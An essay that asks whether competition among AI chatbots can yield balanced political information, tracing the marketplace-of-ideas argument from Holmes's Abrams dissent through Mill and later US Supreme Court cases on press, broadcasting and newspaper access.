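# The marketplace of ideas and AI: can competition among AI systems produce balanced information?

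## The argument and the AI systems it is applied to

The marketplace of ideas is an argument for free speech that compares public debate to a market. If people may say what they like and listeners may choose which ideas to accept, good ideas should gain followers and bad ones lose them, so the government doesn't need to pick the winners. Judges and philosophers have long made this argument about speakers and newspapers, and some AI researchers now make it about chatbots.

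Suppose a voter wants to know whether the government should raise the minimum wage. A newsstand would have shown her several papers with opposing editorials, even if she bought only one. A chatbot gives her one answer, whose content depends a good deal on which chatbot she opened, and if she uses only one, she has no easy way to notice the difference. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, written for the Washington Post, Schaul (2026) put a set of political questions designed by researchers to the models behind the main chatbots. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question and only right-leaning arguments on one. Google's Gemini presented both sides in more than 90 percent of its answers.

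Web search falls between the newsstand and the chatbot because it returns a page of competing links. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) describes an analysis of 27 systems in which chatbot answers covered a wider range of claims than three years earlier, but even the most varied chatbot trailed a simple web search by nearly 19 percent. That figure is for individual systems. A group of narrow systems could still cover a wide range of claims together if each were narrow in a different way, as the marketplace argument requires.

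### Holmes's claim and its modern version

The market comparison dates to 1919, when the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of immigrants who had handed out leaflets against sending American troops to Russia. In a passage of his dissent reprinted in the National Constitution Center's *Abrams v. United States (1919)*, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that people better reach the good they want through "free trade in ideas", and that the best test of a thought's truth is its power to win acceptance in open competition. He concluded that the government should leave even loathsome opinions alone unless they threaten immediate harm.

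A dissent is the written opinion of a judge who disagrees with the court's decision. Dynia (2023) points out in *Dissents and the Supreme Court* that a dissent has no legal effect. It can still influence later law, as this one did.

Holmes was interpreting the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. Courts apply it to every level of government but, with a few narrow exceptions, not to private companies. Freedom Forum's *‘Congress Shall Make No Law’* describes these exceptions, one of which involved a town that a company owned outright. An AI company can therefore give its chatbot a viewpoint, or have it refuse to discuss a whole subject, without violating users' First Amendment rights. If the amendment protects anyone here, it is more likely to be the company. Holmes's argument limits what the government can do and relies on private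 companies to provide a variety of views.

The modern argument starts from the premise that no AI system can be politically neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) defend this premise in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, arguing that a moderate answer is itself a political position and that declining to answer favors whichever side is already stronger. One partial remedy they propose is "neutrality through diversity", in which many differently biased systems together approximate the neutrality that none of them has alone. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, adopt the idea and expect a diversity of AI models to do what a diversity of outlets does in journalism. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made the same comparison in a talk transcribed as *On the importance of Open Source AI*, saying that people need varied AI assistants "for the same reason we need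 a high diversity of the press".

The comparison with the press is weaker than it seems, because AI companies can't check each other's work as newspapers do. A reporter can read a rival's published story, quote it and correct it. A chatbot's answer goes to one person in a private conversation, so competing companies don't see it and can't rebut it.

### What the systems are and who sells them

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that companies use to build chatbots and other products. Its developer trains it by showing it vast numbers of examples and adjusting the strengths of its internal connections, called parameters or "weights", whenever it makes a mistake. Fisher and colleagues note that the data and the people involved in training often introduce bias unintentionally, so a model can be politically biased even if nobody writes political opinions into it.

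The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates the model from the system that people use. GPT-5, for example, is a model; ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and access to the web. One company can also build its chatbot on another company's model. Counting chatbots therefore overstates how many independently trained models there are, and if the slant sits in the model, the smaller number is the one to watch. (Slant here means a consistent lean of a source's answers towards one side of a political dispute.)

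As of December 2026 the main American sellers are OpenAI with ChatGPT, Google with Gemini, Anthropic with Claude, Microsoft with Copilot, Meta, and Elon Musk's SpaceX with Grok. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and Mistral is the most prominent European one. Some small sellers have a declared outlook, such as the right-wing social network Gab, which offers Arya. Vivek (2026) reports in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* that six systems, including Arya, differed sharply in how they handled political questions.

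The leading models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are closed-weight, meaning that customers send questions to the company's service and the company keeps the parameters secret. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run the model on their own machines and modify it. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Mistral have released open-weight models, as has Meta with its Llama series.

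Whether a model is closed or open-weight matters a good deal for the marketplace argument. The seller of a closed model can change the model's viewpoint for every user at once. A university, a newspaper or a political party can retrain an open-weight model to its own outlook without building a leading system from scratch, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The report also describes the risks of this openness. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and others can remove its safeguards fairly easily.

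### Where a system gets its viewpoint

A viewpoint can enter an AI system at four points: the training data, later training on human or written preferences, the developer's standing instructions, and the material the system looks up when it answers. Ball and Hackemann describe the first three as layers of control, each cheaper to change than the one before but shallower in effect.

Developers begin by training a model on a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, after filtering out duplicates and material they consider low-quality or harmful. These filters can also remove political subjects. Ball and Hackemann cite press reports that Chinese companies screen their data for keywords that conflict with "core socialist values". The model cannot produce what the developer leaves out at this stage unless someone supplies it later. Researchers have also found that Western models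 censor themselves when users write in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the available text. The companies that built those models need not have intended this. This weakens the case for relying on competition, since rivals that train on the same public text can inherit the same gaps.

The developer then trains the raw model further to make it a usable assistant. In one common method, the developer asks people which answers they prefer, trains a second model to predict their preferences, and adjusts the first model to score well on those predictions. Whoever chooses these people has some influence over the politics of the result. Alternatively, the developer writes down principles and trains the model to critique and revise its answers using them, as Anthropic does in its "Constitutional AI" method. The developer can then change the model's viewpoint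 by rewriting the principles and retraining it, without recruiting new judges. Governments can influence this stage too. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

The easiest way for a developer to change an AI system's answers is to edit its "system prompt". This is text, usually hidden from the user, that the developer places before a conversation to set the system's role and limits. Musk announced that he would "fix" answers from Grok that he disagreed with, and its tone soon shifted, apparently because the company had edited this text. The episode also suggests that such edits give developers only crude control. The edits included an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", and Grok went on to produce antisemitic answers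 and praise Hitler.

The fourth route is grounding, or supplying a model with search results or documents when it answers so that it can report recent facts. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *AI, Antitrust, and the Future of the Marketplace of Ideas* gives an example from October 2025, the month after the commentator Charlie Kirk was assassinated. Gemini, which could use Google's search index, described the killing correctly, while ChatGPT and Claude answered as though Kirk were alive. This one anecdote is weak evidence of the three systems' general quality, but it shows how much an answer about current politics can depend on the search engine.

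By the 2026 midterm elections, AI models routinely searched the web to answer questions about elections. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same question about each of 35 Senate races, every day for 18 days, and collected more than 15,750 answers. Most pairs of models shared fewer than one in ten sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude cited hardly any of either and drew more than half of its sources from the news.

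That looks like the varied newsstand the argument calls for, though I would be wary of reading source lists that way.

Different links can lead to the same reporting, particularly when the outlet a model cites most is an aggregator, as Yahoo was for Claude. One person can also influence several systems at once. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses Washington Post tests of the Ballot Brief, a site that one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the election. ChatGPT cited it in 22 percent of its election answers and Copilot in 75 percent. Claude relied on nonprofit voter guides at first, but by the second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief too.

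### Five conditions

Roughly five conditions must hold for competition among these systems to leave the public well informed. The list is a way to organise the argument. Holmes set out no such conditions, and Fisher and colleagues do not divide it this way.

- Open entry: developers with different outlooks can build a competitive AI system and reach users with it. Ball and Hackemann call the present market an oligopoly, concentrated in the United States and China.
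- Real difference: the systems on offer differ in viewpoint and make different mistakes. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the point that competition can reduce bias when models are about equally accurate overall but lean in different directions.
- Comparison by users: people consult several systems, or choose one knowing how it leans.
- Reward for accuracy: systems that inform people better gain users, and those that inform them worse lose users. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's article doubts that this holds where advertising pays the bills, because false and divisive material can hold attention just as well.
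- Government restraint: the state does not decide which viewpoints AI systems may or must express. China's 2023 rules, which require AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values", plainly fail this one.

The conditions depend on each other. New entrants add little if they all train on the same text, and differences between systems don't help a person who uses only one. The third condition could also work against balance. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer models that reinforce their own views, so well-informed users on each side could choose a chatbot that agrees with them. Users can still learn which way their chatbot leans without comparing systems themselves if journalists run the tests and publish the results, as the Post did.

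### Truth, balance and dispersed control

People who invoke the marketplace of ideas often hope for different things. Holmes wrote about truth, with the better-founded idea winning acceptance. Fisher and colleagues want balance, meaning that the public can hear the main views on a disputed question. Ball and Hackemann also want dispersed control, so that no company or government can decide what everyone is told.

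A market could deliver any of these without the others. Control could be dispersed among ten rival companies, each deciding independently what its chatbot says, and all ten chatbots could still lean the same way. The Post's results suggest this pattern, since even Grok, which its makers market as having conservative views, cited left-leaning arguments more often on average. Balance also does not require a market. A single dominant company could present both sides of every dispute, much as Gemini mostly did in the same test, but it could stop at any time.

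Truth and balance can conflict. Fisher and colleagues mention the question of whether human activity causes climate change as a hard case for any rule about neutral answers. A system that gives equal space to both answers is balanced in one sense but misleading about the evidence. When a dispute is about values, such as how much inequality a country should accept, there may be no correct answer for competition to produce, and balance is the more sensible goal.

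American law treats a wide range of views as a goal but limits how the state may pursue it. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, the Supreme Court's majority wrote that states are right to want the public to have access to many views. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *NetChoice and the “Informational Interest”* quotes a passage in which the majority added that the First Amendment serves this aim by stopping the government from tilting public debate. That restriction applies to the state but not to a private company that comes to answer most of the public's questions.

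The three outcomes also need different evidence. Accuracy on questions with known answers is evidence about truth, and the spread of arguments across systems is evidence about balance. Assessing dispersed control requires knowing who owns the models, who can alter them, and whose search index they depend on.

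## What Holmes argued in Abrams v. United States

Holmes's dissent concerned the convictions of a group of immigrants from Russia. In August 1918, while the United States was at war with Germany, they threw copies of two leaflets from a building in Manhattan. The English one, signed "Revolutionists", called President Woodrow Wilson a coward and a hypocrite for sending troops to Russia after the revolution there. The Yiddish one told workers in ammunition factories that their bullets would kill Russian revolutionaries as well as Germans, and urged a general strike.

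A jury convicted Jacob Abrams, who had printed the leaflets, and four others under the Sedition Act of 1918, which had widened the Espionage Act of 1917. The provision that divided the justices made it a crime to urge any cut in production "necessary or essential to the prosecution of the war" with intent to hinder the war effort, as quoted in Middle Tennessee State University's *Abrams v. United States*. The longest sentences were twenty years. In November 1919 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions 7 to 2.

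Justice John Clarke, writing for the majority, reasoned that the defendants had plainly called for a general strike, which would naturally defeat the government's war plans. Holmes replied that the law required them to have actually aimed to hinder the war with Germany. Their aim was to help Russia, and a note on the English leaflet even said that its writers hated German militarism. In the excerpts reprinted by the National Constitution Center, Holmes allowed that two phrases in the leaflets, taken literally, might have hampered the war as a side effect, but he thought this far too little to prove intent. He had no sympathy for the defendants' politics, which he called a "creed of ignorance and immaturity", but he objected that the courts were punishing them for holding it.

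After discussing criminal intent, Holmes turned to the First Amendment, the part that made his dissent significant. Clarke had dealt with the First Amendment in one sentence by citing *Schenck v. United States*, an earlier case in which Holmes himself had written the Court's opinion.

### Eight months earlier

Charles Schenck was general secretary of the Socialist Party in Philadelphia, which had mailed circulars against the draft. On March 3, 1919, Holmes, writing for a unanimous Court, upheld Schenck's conviction under a wartime law (Mosvick, 2022, *On this day, the Supreme Court speaks on the First Amendment*). Holmes asked whether the words created "a clear and present danger" of a harm that Congress had the right to prevent, and he compared the circular to falsely shouting fire in a theatre. A week later he wrote two more unanimous opinions upholding convictions under the same law.

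In *Abrams*, Holmes insisted that he still thought all three cases were rightly decided. Scholars disagree about whether to believe him. The legal historian Healy argues in *Holmes, Speech and the Power of Ideas* that Holmes changed his mind, and that he had announced the danger test in *Schenck* without really applying it. Others find the opinions consistent because Schenck had appealed directly to drafted men and Abrams had not.

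Friends put pressure on Holmes. Chauvin (2025), in *Understanding Free Speech Values at the Supreme Court*, reviews a book that traces the change partly to two men at Harvard. Harold Laski persuaded Holmes to reread John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, and Zechariah Chafee published an article criticising Holmes's wartime opinions, after which Laski brought Chafee and Holmes together. Mill can't be the whole explanation, though. Ten Cate (2010), in *Speech, Truth, and Freedom*, points out that Holmes reread *On Liberty* very shortly before the March decisions and still ruled against Schenck.

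Holmes did change his starting point. Blasi (1997), in *Reading Holmes through the Lens of Schauer*, observes that in the March opinions Holmes starts from speech the government must be able to punish, such as the false shout of fire or advice to commit murder, and considers how closely the case resembles it. In the *Abrams* dissent, he starts from speech that a free country has to allow. His example was a patriot who thinks the government is wasting money on the wrong weapons and argues for making fewer of them. A loose reading of the law would make that patriot a criminal. Congress, Holmes wrote, "certainly cannot forbid all effort to change the mind of the country".

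### From certainty to free trade in ideas

The best-known paragraph, near the end, opens by conceding much to the other side. Holmes wrote that persecuting people for their opinions is "perfectly logical" for anyone who is sure of being right, has the power to act and badly wants a certain result. Such a person naturally writes his wishes into law and sweeps away opposition. Letting his opponents talk suggests that he thinks their talk harmless, doesn't much care about the outcome, or doubts his own power or premises.

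Holmes answers that people ought to doubt their convictions, because "time has upset many fighting faiths". People once fought for beliefs that have since collapsed, and they felt no less sure than anyone does now. He had made the same point a year earlier in his essay *Natural Law*, reprinted by Teaching American History, where he wrote that "certitude is not the test of certainty". His argument rests on experience, since he had already conceded that persecution is logical.

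If feeling certain is a poor guide, people need another test, and the best one Holmes could offer was whether an idea wins acceptance against its rivals. He added that the result matters because truth is the only ground on which people's wishes "safely can be carried out". Blasi takes this as a practical claim that people, however much their wishes conflict, do better to act on beliefs that have survived criticism. A government that goes to war on a false belief about its enemy is unlikely to get what it wanted, even with a united country behind it.

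The argument has a gap here, because doubt alone doesn't favour free speech. Someone who thinks nobody can know the truth might conclude that the government may as well impose one view and keep the peace. Ten Cate cites the legal scholar Thomas Grey for the objection that general scepticism supports neither open debate nor a majority's right to suppress it.

Holmes appealed to the Constitution. He wrote that free trade in ideas is "at any rate" the theory of the American Constitution, which is "an experiment, as all life is an experiment". The country had already chosen to try open discussion, and his duty as a judge was to keep the experiment running. The government had argued that the First Amendment left in force the old crime of seditious libel, meaning criticism that brings the government into disrepute. Holmes replied that the United States had shown its regret for the Sedition Act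 of 1798 by repaying the fines imposed under it.

Holmes relied on time and argument to correct bad ideas, so he would let the government punish speech only when there is no time for argument, because the speech threatens immediate harm or the speaker intends to cause it. A danger that is large but not immediate is not enough, and Holmes wanted to protect even opinions that people "believe to be fraught with death". Ten Cate explains that speed should matter more than size to someone with Holmes's outlook, because a dangerous idea that spreads slowly has to overcome counter-arguments and people's reluctance to change their minds, whereas sudden violence can end the contest before a majority has formed on either side.

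### Milton and Mill promised more

The poet John Milton described debate as a contest long before Holmes did. He was writing in 1644, during the English Civil War, after Parliament had ordered that censors approve texts before anyone printed them. Cambridge University Library's *To Know, to Utter, and to Argue Freely* links his protest to the Puritan belief that people must reach truth by their own judgement. Milton wrote in *Areopagitica* that truth is "strong next to the Almighty" and that nobody had ever seen it lose to falsehood "in a free and open encounter".

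Milton's argument covered less than Holmes's, though it sounds like a stronger defence of free speech. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, notes that Milton objected to censorship before publication but mostly accepted punishment afterwards. The *Abrams* defendants did not need permission to print their leaflets and went to prison for what the leaflets said, so Milton's objection to licensing would not have helped them.

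In *On Liberty*, Mill (1859) rejected Milton's kind of confidence, calling the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution one of those "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplace. By his count, the Reformation had broken out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities had put it down each time. He thought the only advantage of a true idea was that people in later ages might rediscover it, until it appeared when nobody was able or willing to suppress it.

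Mill's case for hearing unpopular opinions therefore doesn't depend on truth winning every fight. He considered three possibilities. The unpopular opinion may be true, in which case silencing it deprives everyone of the truth. It may be partly true, and then the accepted view needs the missing part. Or it may be entirely false, and people should still hear it, because those who never have to defend a true belief forget the reasons for it and eventually what it means. (Mill counted forgetting the reasons and losing the meaning separately, so his own summary lists four grounds.)

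Mill also wrote that truth has a chance only so far as every side finds advocates and people listen to them. He didn't expect debate to convert committed partisans, and thought it often made them more partisan, but he believed it helped calmer bystanders who heard both sides. This is close to the condition called comparison by users, which has no equivalent in Holmes's paragraph. The hope that ten differently biased chatbots will leave the public better informed therefore relies more on Mill than on Holmes, and by Mill's reasoning it depends on how many people consult more than one.

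Holmes expected less of people's reasoning than Mill did. In his 1918 essay he traced deep preferences mostly to upbringing and compared them to tastes, writing that "you cannot argue a man into liking a glass of beer". Ten Cate concludes that Mill wanted free speech to help individuals reason their way closer to the truth, while Holmes wanted it so that a society could change direction when enough of its members wished to.

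### What Holmes meant by truth

The most disputed phrase in the dissent is "the best test of truth." On one reading, Holmes believed that truth is whatever survives. Some of his other writing supports this reading. In the 1918 essay he recalled saying when young that truth was the majority vote of whichever nation could beat all the others, and in an 1899 article he described a struggle for life among ideas. NLNRAC's *Oliver Wendell Holmes, Jr. and the Natural Law* finds in the dissent a Darwinian confidence that society need not fear whatever triumphs. Ten Cate is more sympathetic but also thinks that "truth" in *Abrams* is best understood as the outcome of a battle for dominance.

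If that is what Holmes meant, his argument is of little use to anyone who wants to know whether competition informs people well, because a rumour that spread faster than its correction would count as true and the market could never be wrong. The essay is a little more careful than this. Holmes defended his youthful remark only so far as it implied that people test their beliefs against a majority, "present or an imagined future". On this view, agreement is evidence, which later agreement can overturn. He also had ordinary cases in mind. If he thought he was sitting at a table and everyone else in the room disagreed, he would suspect that something was wrong with him.

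Blasi offers a more modest interpretation, in which Holmes was proposing a rule for governments that make mistakes. Blasi takes the word "safely" to mean safe from officials who override other people's wishes in the name of a truth that nobody has been free to challenge. On this reading, the one merit of open competition is that it is the most workable alternative to letting the authorities decide. This can be true even if competition produces wrong answers quite often, so long as official answers would be worse or harder to correct.

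The modest reading fits Holmes's paragraph better. He begins with a persecutor who has the power to make law, stresses how little anyone knows, and ends with a limit on what the law may punish. This reading also gives supporters of the marketplace argument less to rely on, because a reason to distrust an official arbiter of truth is not by itself a reason to trust what the public ends up believing without one.

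Holmes wrote of "the competition of the market" but never used the phrase "marketplace of ideas", which others attached to his argument. In *Holmes and the Marketplace of Ideas*, Blasi (2005) argues that the phrase has misdirected the defence of free speech by focusing attention on the search for truth and on self-government. People who think mainly of a market tend to overlook that free speech can also protect individual autonomy, encourage good character and check abuses of power. Their case then rests on the unconvincing claim that answering provocative speech with more speech produces sound collective judgement. The phrase also invites proposals to redistribute the power to communicate so that the market works as promised, which Blasi considers dangerous.

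The leaflets were poor contributions to knowledge, and Holmes called one of them silly. Under Blasi's preferred emphasis on checking power, they had some value simply because someone was willing to call the president a coward in wartime. If the same emphasis were applied to chatbots, it would matter less whether their errors cancel out and more whether people can still get a frank answer about the failures of a government or of the company that made the chatbot.

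### Competition without laissez-faire

Holmes thought that legislatures could regulate the labour market if voters wanted them to, and that judges had no business imposing an economic theory. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a state limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. Holmes dissented, writing that the Fourteenth Amendment "does not enact Mr. Herbert Spencer's Social Statics", a book by the English philosopher best known for defending laissez-faire. His record as a judge suggests that he was not simply extending a belief in free markets to speech.

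Holmes deferred to lawmakers on bakers' hours but not on leaflets. Healy regards *Abrams* as a departure from the judicial restraint that had been Holmes's main contribution on the Court, one that forced him to explain himself. Ten Cate's account suggests a way to reconcile the two dissents. A majority had already chosen the limit on bakers' hours, while the leaflets were an attempt, however feeble, to win people over to a new view. On this reading, Holmes would let majorities govern in either case, provided that the current minority may try to replace them.

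He also knew that competition can be lopsided. As a Massachusetts judge in 1896, he dissented from an order that stopped strikers from posting two men outside a business to turn customers away. Ten Cate quotes his reasoning that the combined strength of employers was already "patent and powerful", so workers had to combine too if the battle was to be fair. When he later wrote about the competition of ideas in *Abrams*, he made no similar point about speech.

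### Who was speaking in 1919

Holmes does not discuss balance, concentrated ownership or who can afford to speak in the famous paragraph, and the case gave him no reason to. The defendants were a handful of immigrants with a basement press, whose leaflets he dismissed as "poor and puny anonymities". Of the parties in the case, only the government had any power over what people could say, and it had used that power to send the defendants to prison.

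The idea that private power can restrict speech predates Abrams. Mill wrote in 1859 that public opinion can silence anyone who isn't rich as effectively as law can, because losing one's livelihood is about as bad as going to jail. Holmes had read this passage twice, the second time in 1919, but did not use it in his dissent.

Applying Holmes's argument to AI companies therefore extends it in two ways. First, the speakers are now some of the largest companies in the world, and the worry is that a few of them could narrow what the public hears without any official telling them to. Second, the argument is now used to support a broader claim. Holmes argued that the government should not punish opinions, and he said he was speaking only of "expressions of opinion and exhortations". The modern claim is that competing companies will together give people balanced information, including on questions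 of fact. Holmes's doubts about official certainty support government restraint, but they are not evidence that the companies will differ from one another, that users will compare them or that the more accurate ones will prosper.

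## How courts turned the dissent into doctrine

Only Justice Louis Brandeis joined Holmes's dissent in *Abrams*, and eight years later Brandeis wrote the other famous early statement of the argument, in *Whitney v. California* (1927). Anita Whitney had helped found a communist party in California, and a jury convicted her under a state law against organising groups that advocated violence as a means of political change. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction. Brandeis agreed because he thought she had not properly raised the question of danger at trial, but he wrote a separate opinion, which Holmes joined. He argued that where there is time to expose falsehood through discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence".

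People who quote "more speech" often leave out the condition that there be time for discussion, which Brandeis shared with Holmes. Brandeis expected more of citizens than Holmes, who asked little more of them than to tolerate each other's opinions. Brandeis regarded public discussion as a political duty and an inert people as the greatest menace to freedom. His remedy also requires that someone answer the falsehood and that the people who heard it hear the answer.

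For a long time, justices could recite the argument and still rule against the speaker. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that the First Amendment rests on "the hypothesis that speech can rebut speech", but that the value of speech must sometimes yield to other values. The Supreme Court affirmed the convictions of leaders of the Communist Party. The Court did not overrule *Whitney* until *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). It then held that the government may punish advocacy only when the speaker means to incite immediate lawless action and is likely to succeed, a standard close to what Holmes had wanted in 1919.

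### How the market became a marketplace

Holmes had written only of "the competition of the market". The phrase marketplace of ideas appeared in a Supreme Court opinion in 1953, in *United States v. Rumely*. The Court threw out Edward Rumely's contempt conviction for refusing to tell a House committee on lobbying who had bought his organisation's political books in bulk for redistribution. It did so without deciding the constitutional question. Justice Felix Frankfurter read the committee's authority over "lobbying activities" as covering direct approaches to Congress, not attempts to persuade the public through books.

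Vile's *United States v. Rumely* recounts that Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, thought this reading avoided the issue and would have held the inquiry unconstitutional. Douglas wrote that Rumely, like any publisher, was bidding for people's minds in the "market place of ideas". He was worried about the customers, and a passage reprinted in History of Information's *Once the government can demand of a publisher the names of the purchasers* warns that government demands for buyers' names would harass the press about as seriously as censorship.

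Several reference works credit the phrase to a later case. The Free Speech Center's *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, from an encyclopedia at Middle Tennessee State University, dates a justice's first use of it to 1965. Douglas used it twelve years earlier, but he wrote "market place" as two words. That may be why FIRE's *Lamont, dba Basic Pamphlets v. Postmaster General* describes the 1965 case only as the first to contain the "precise" phrase.

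That case also concerned readers. A 1962 law required the Post Office to hold unsealed mail from abroad that officials judged to be "communist political propaganda". The Post Office sent the addressee a card, and if he didn't return it within 20 days, the Post Office destroyed the item and assumed he didn't want similar mail in future. Until March 1965 it also kept a list of people who had asked for such material. When the Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher, he sued instead of returning the card.

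In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), Justice Douglas wrote for the Supreme Court that making a reader ask the government for his own mail abridged his First Amendment rights. He reasoned that a schoolteacher without tenure might fear disaster if she asked for mail that federal officials had condemned as propaganda. The decision was the first in which the Court struck down an act of Congress for violating freedom of speech or the press.

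Justice William Brennan agreed but wanted to explain whose right was at stake, since the sender was a foreign government, which might have no First Amendment rights. He reasoned that readers have their own right to receive publications, because spreading ideas achieves nothing if the people who want to read them can't. He wrote that a "marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers" would be barren. In *Abrams*, Holmes had described ideas competing for acceptance but had not given any rights to the people who decide whether to accept them. The right Brennan described could matter for chatbots, because a reader's right to receive an answer need not depend on whether the machine has any right to give it.

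Brennan used the listener's interest to stop the government from interfering with a reader's mail. Other justices soon used it to support regulation. If the First Amendment is meant to let people hear a range of ideas, a private company that narrows the range looks like a problem the government might fix. The Court has accepted this reasoning when the government was removing a barrier to competition, but has usually rejected it when the government was telling a speaker what to include.

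### Breaking up a private barrier

The Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative through which more than 1,200 newspapers pooled their news. Its bylaws forbade members to sell news to nonmembers and let each member obstruct an application from a local competitor. If the member objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the membership and had to pay 10 percent of everything the AP had collected since 1900 from members that published in the same city at the same time of day. For a new morning paper in New York, the payment was $1,432,142.73. A paper that would compete with no existing member could join without paying.

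The government sued under the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies and agreements that restrain trade. The publishers replied that applying the act to them would violate freedom of the press. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled against them five to three. Justice Black wrote that the First Amendment rests on the assumption that the public is best served by the widest possible spread of information from "diverse and antagonistic sources", which was a reason to apply the Sherman Act to the publishers. He wrote that the Constitution protects freedom to publish but not "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing".

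The publishers pointed out that the public wasn't missing any AP news, since readers in any city could get it by buying the local member's paper. Black answered that the law protects competition even when the restricted product is not indispensable. The District Court had found that no single newspaper could afford to gather the world's news alone, so a rival shut out of the AP started with a serious handicap. In 26 cities, the established papers' contracts with the two other big news agencies would also make a newcomer pay large sums for those agencies' services.

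Black limited the ruling in a footnote that later became important. The lower court's order only stopped the AP and its members from combining, for their own financial advantage, to limit who else could publish the news. It did not make them print anything they didn't want to. Black noted that the only compulsion to print in the record came from the AP's own bylaws, which required members to carry some of its reports.

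Black had compared publishers to sellers of food, steel and aluminium. According to the Free Speech Center's *Associated Press v. United States*, Frankfurter agreed with the result but objected that truth and understanding "are not wares like peanuts or potatoes". Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting, thought the United Press and the International News Service provided healthy competition. Justice Frank Murphy feared that the decision would open the way to more dangerous interference with the press.

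The remedy did more for what this report calls open entry than for real difference. Opening the AP let more newspapers print the same AP stories, much as several companies can now build chatbots on one foundation model. These newspapers could write their own editorials and choose their own front pages, which is probably most of what Black meant by antagonistic sources, but the ruling did not require variety in the underlying reporting.

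### Reply time on the radio

In broadcasting, the Court considered a much more intrusive kind of rule. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, had long imposed a "fairness doctrine" that required stations to cover public issues and give each side fair coverage. Stations also had to offer reply time to anyone attacked personally on air. In 1964 a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a radio preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook, who had written a book critical of Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential candidate. The FCC ordered the station to send Cook a transcript and give him time to reply, whether or not he would pay for it.

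The Supreme Court's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) upheld that order and the FCC's rules on personal attacks and political editorials. Far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, and if everyone transmitted at once nobody would be heard, so the government had to refuse some of them a licence. Justice Byron White reasoned that it could therefore treat those who got one as stand-ins for the whole community. According to the Free Speech Center's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission*, he thought the government could have gone further than requiring stations to air replies and made rival users share a frequency by the day or the week. White wrote that the right of viewers and listeners, not that of broadcasters, "is paramount", and that the purpose of the First Amendment was to preserve an uninhibited marketplace of ideas.

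The broadcasters warned that stations would avoid controversial subjects to escape the duty to air replies. White considered that speculative. The Supreme Court also declined to find that the airwaves were no longer scarce, because new uses for them had kept pace with better technology.

Scarcity is an awkward basis for the rule, though. Printing presses don't interfere with each other as radio signals do, but few people could afford to start a daily newspaper, and in many places a radio station would have been easier to start. The FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987 after concluding that it did chill broadcasters' speech, according to the editors' notes on *Tornillo* in a Princeton casebook. Ten years later, in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, the Court refused to extend the reasoning in *Red Lion* to the internet, where it found neither scarce frequencies nor a long history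 of regulation.

### A reply to the *Miami Herald*

Florida had a similar rule for newspapers. When a paper attacked a political candidate's character or official record, the candidate could demand that it print his reply free of charge, as prominently as the original and in the same type. In 1972 the *Miami Herald* published two editorials against Pat Tornillo, who was running for the state legislature, and refused to print his answers. Tornillo sued. Florida's highest court ruled for him, reasoning that the law added to free expression without taking any away. In a sense, the law turned Brandeis's remedy of more speech into a legal duty and required that the reply reach the same readers.

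In the Supreme Court's opinion in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974), Chief Justice Warren Burger spent pages on the case for such a law, setting out the history as Tornillo's supporters told it. In 1791, when the states ratified the First Amendment, individual newspapers were often narrow and fiercely partisan, but together they offered a wide range of opinion. Starting a newspaper was cheap, and anyone with an unpopular view could also print a pamphlet. "A true marketplace of ideas existed" because people could enter it fairly easily.

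By the 1970s, the argument continued, that marketplace had disappeared. Newspapers had become big businesses, and far fewer of them served a larger reading public. Chains owned many of the remaining papers, and national services supplied the same reporting and commentary to papers across the country. Many towns had only one paper, whose owner might also own the local television and radio stations. Starting more newspapers, the natural remedy, was almost impossible because of the same economics that had closed so many old ones. Burger quoted Douglas's complaint that a paper with a local monopoly seldom presents two sides of an issue.

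Every justice then voted to strike down the law.

Burger objected to the remedy without showing that the history was wrong. He had reported the history as one side's claim, with phrases such as "it is urged", and half a century later Justice Elena Kagan read the opinion as showing some sympathy for that claim. A responsible press is desirable, Burger wrote, but "like many other virtues it cannot be legislated". He gave several reasons for his objection, some stronger than others.

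Tornillo had argued that the law left the *Herald* free to print whatever it liked. Burger replied that an order to publish something restricts an editor in the same way as an order not to. The duty also fell only on papers that had criticised a candidate, which made it a penalty for what they had printed. To comply, they had to use typesetting, materials and space that they could have given to something else.

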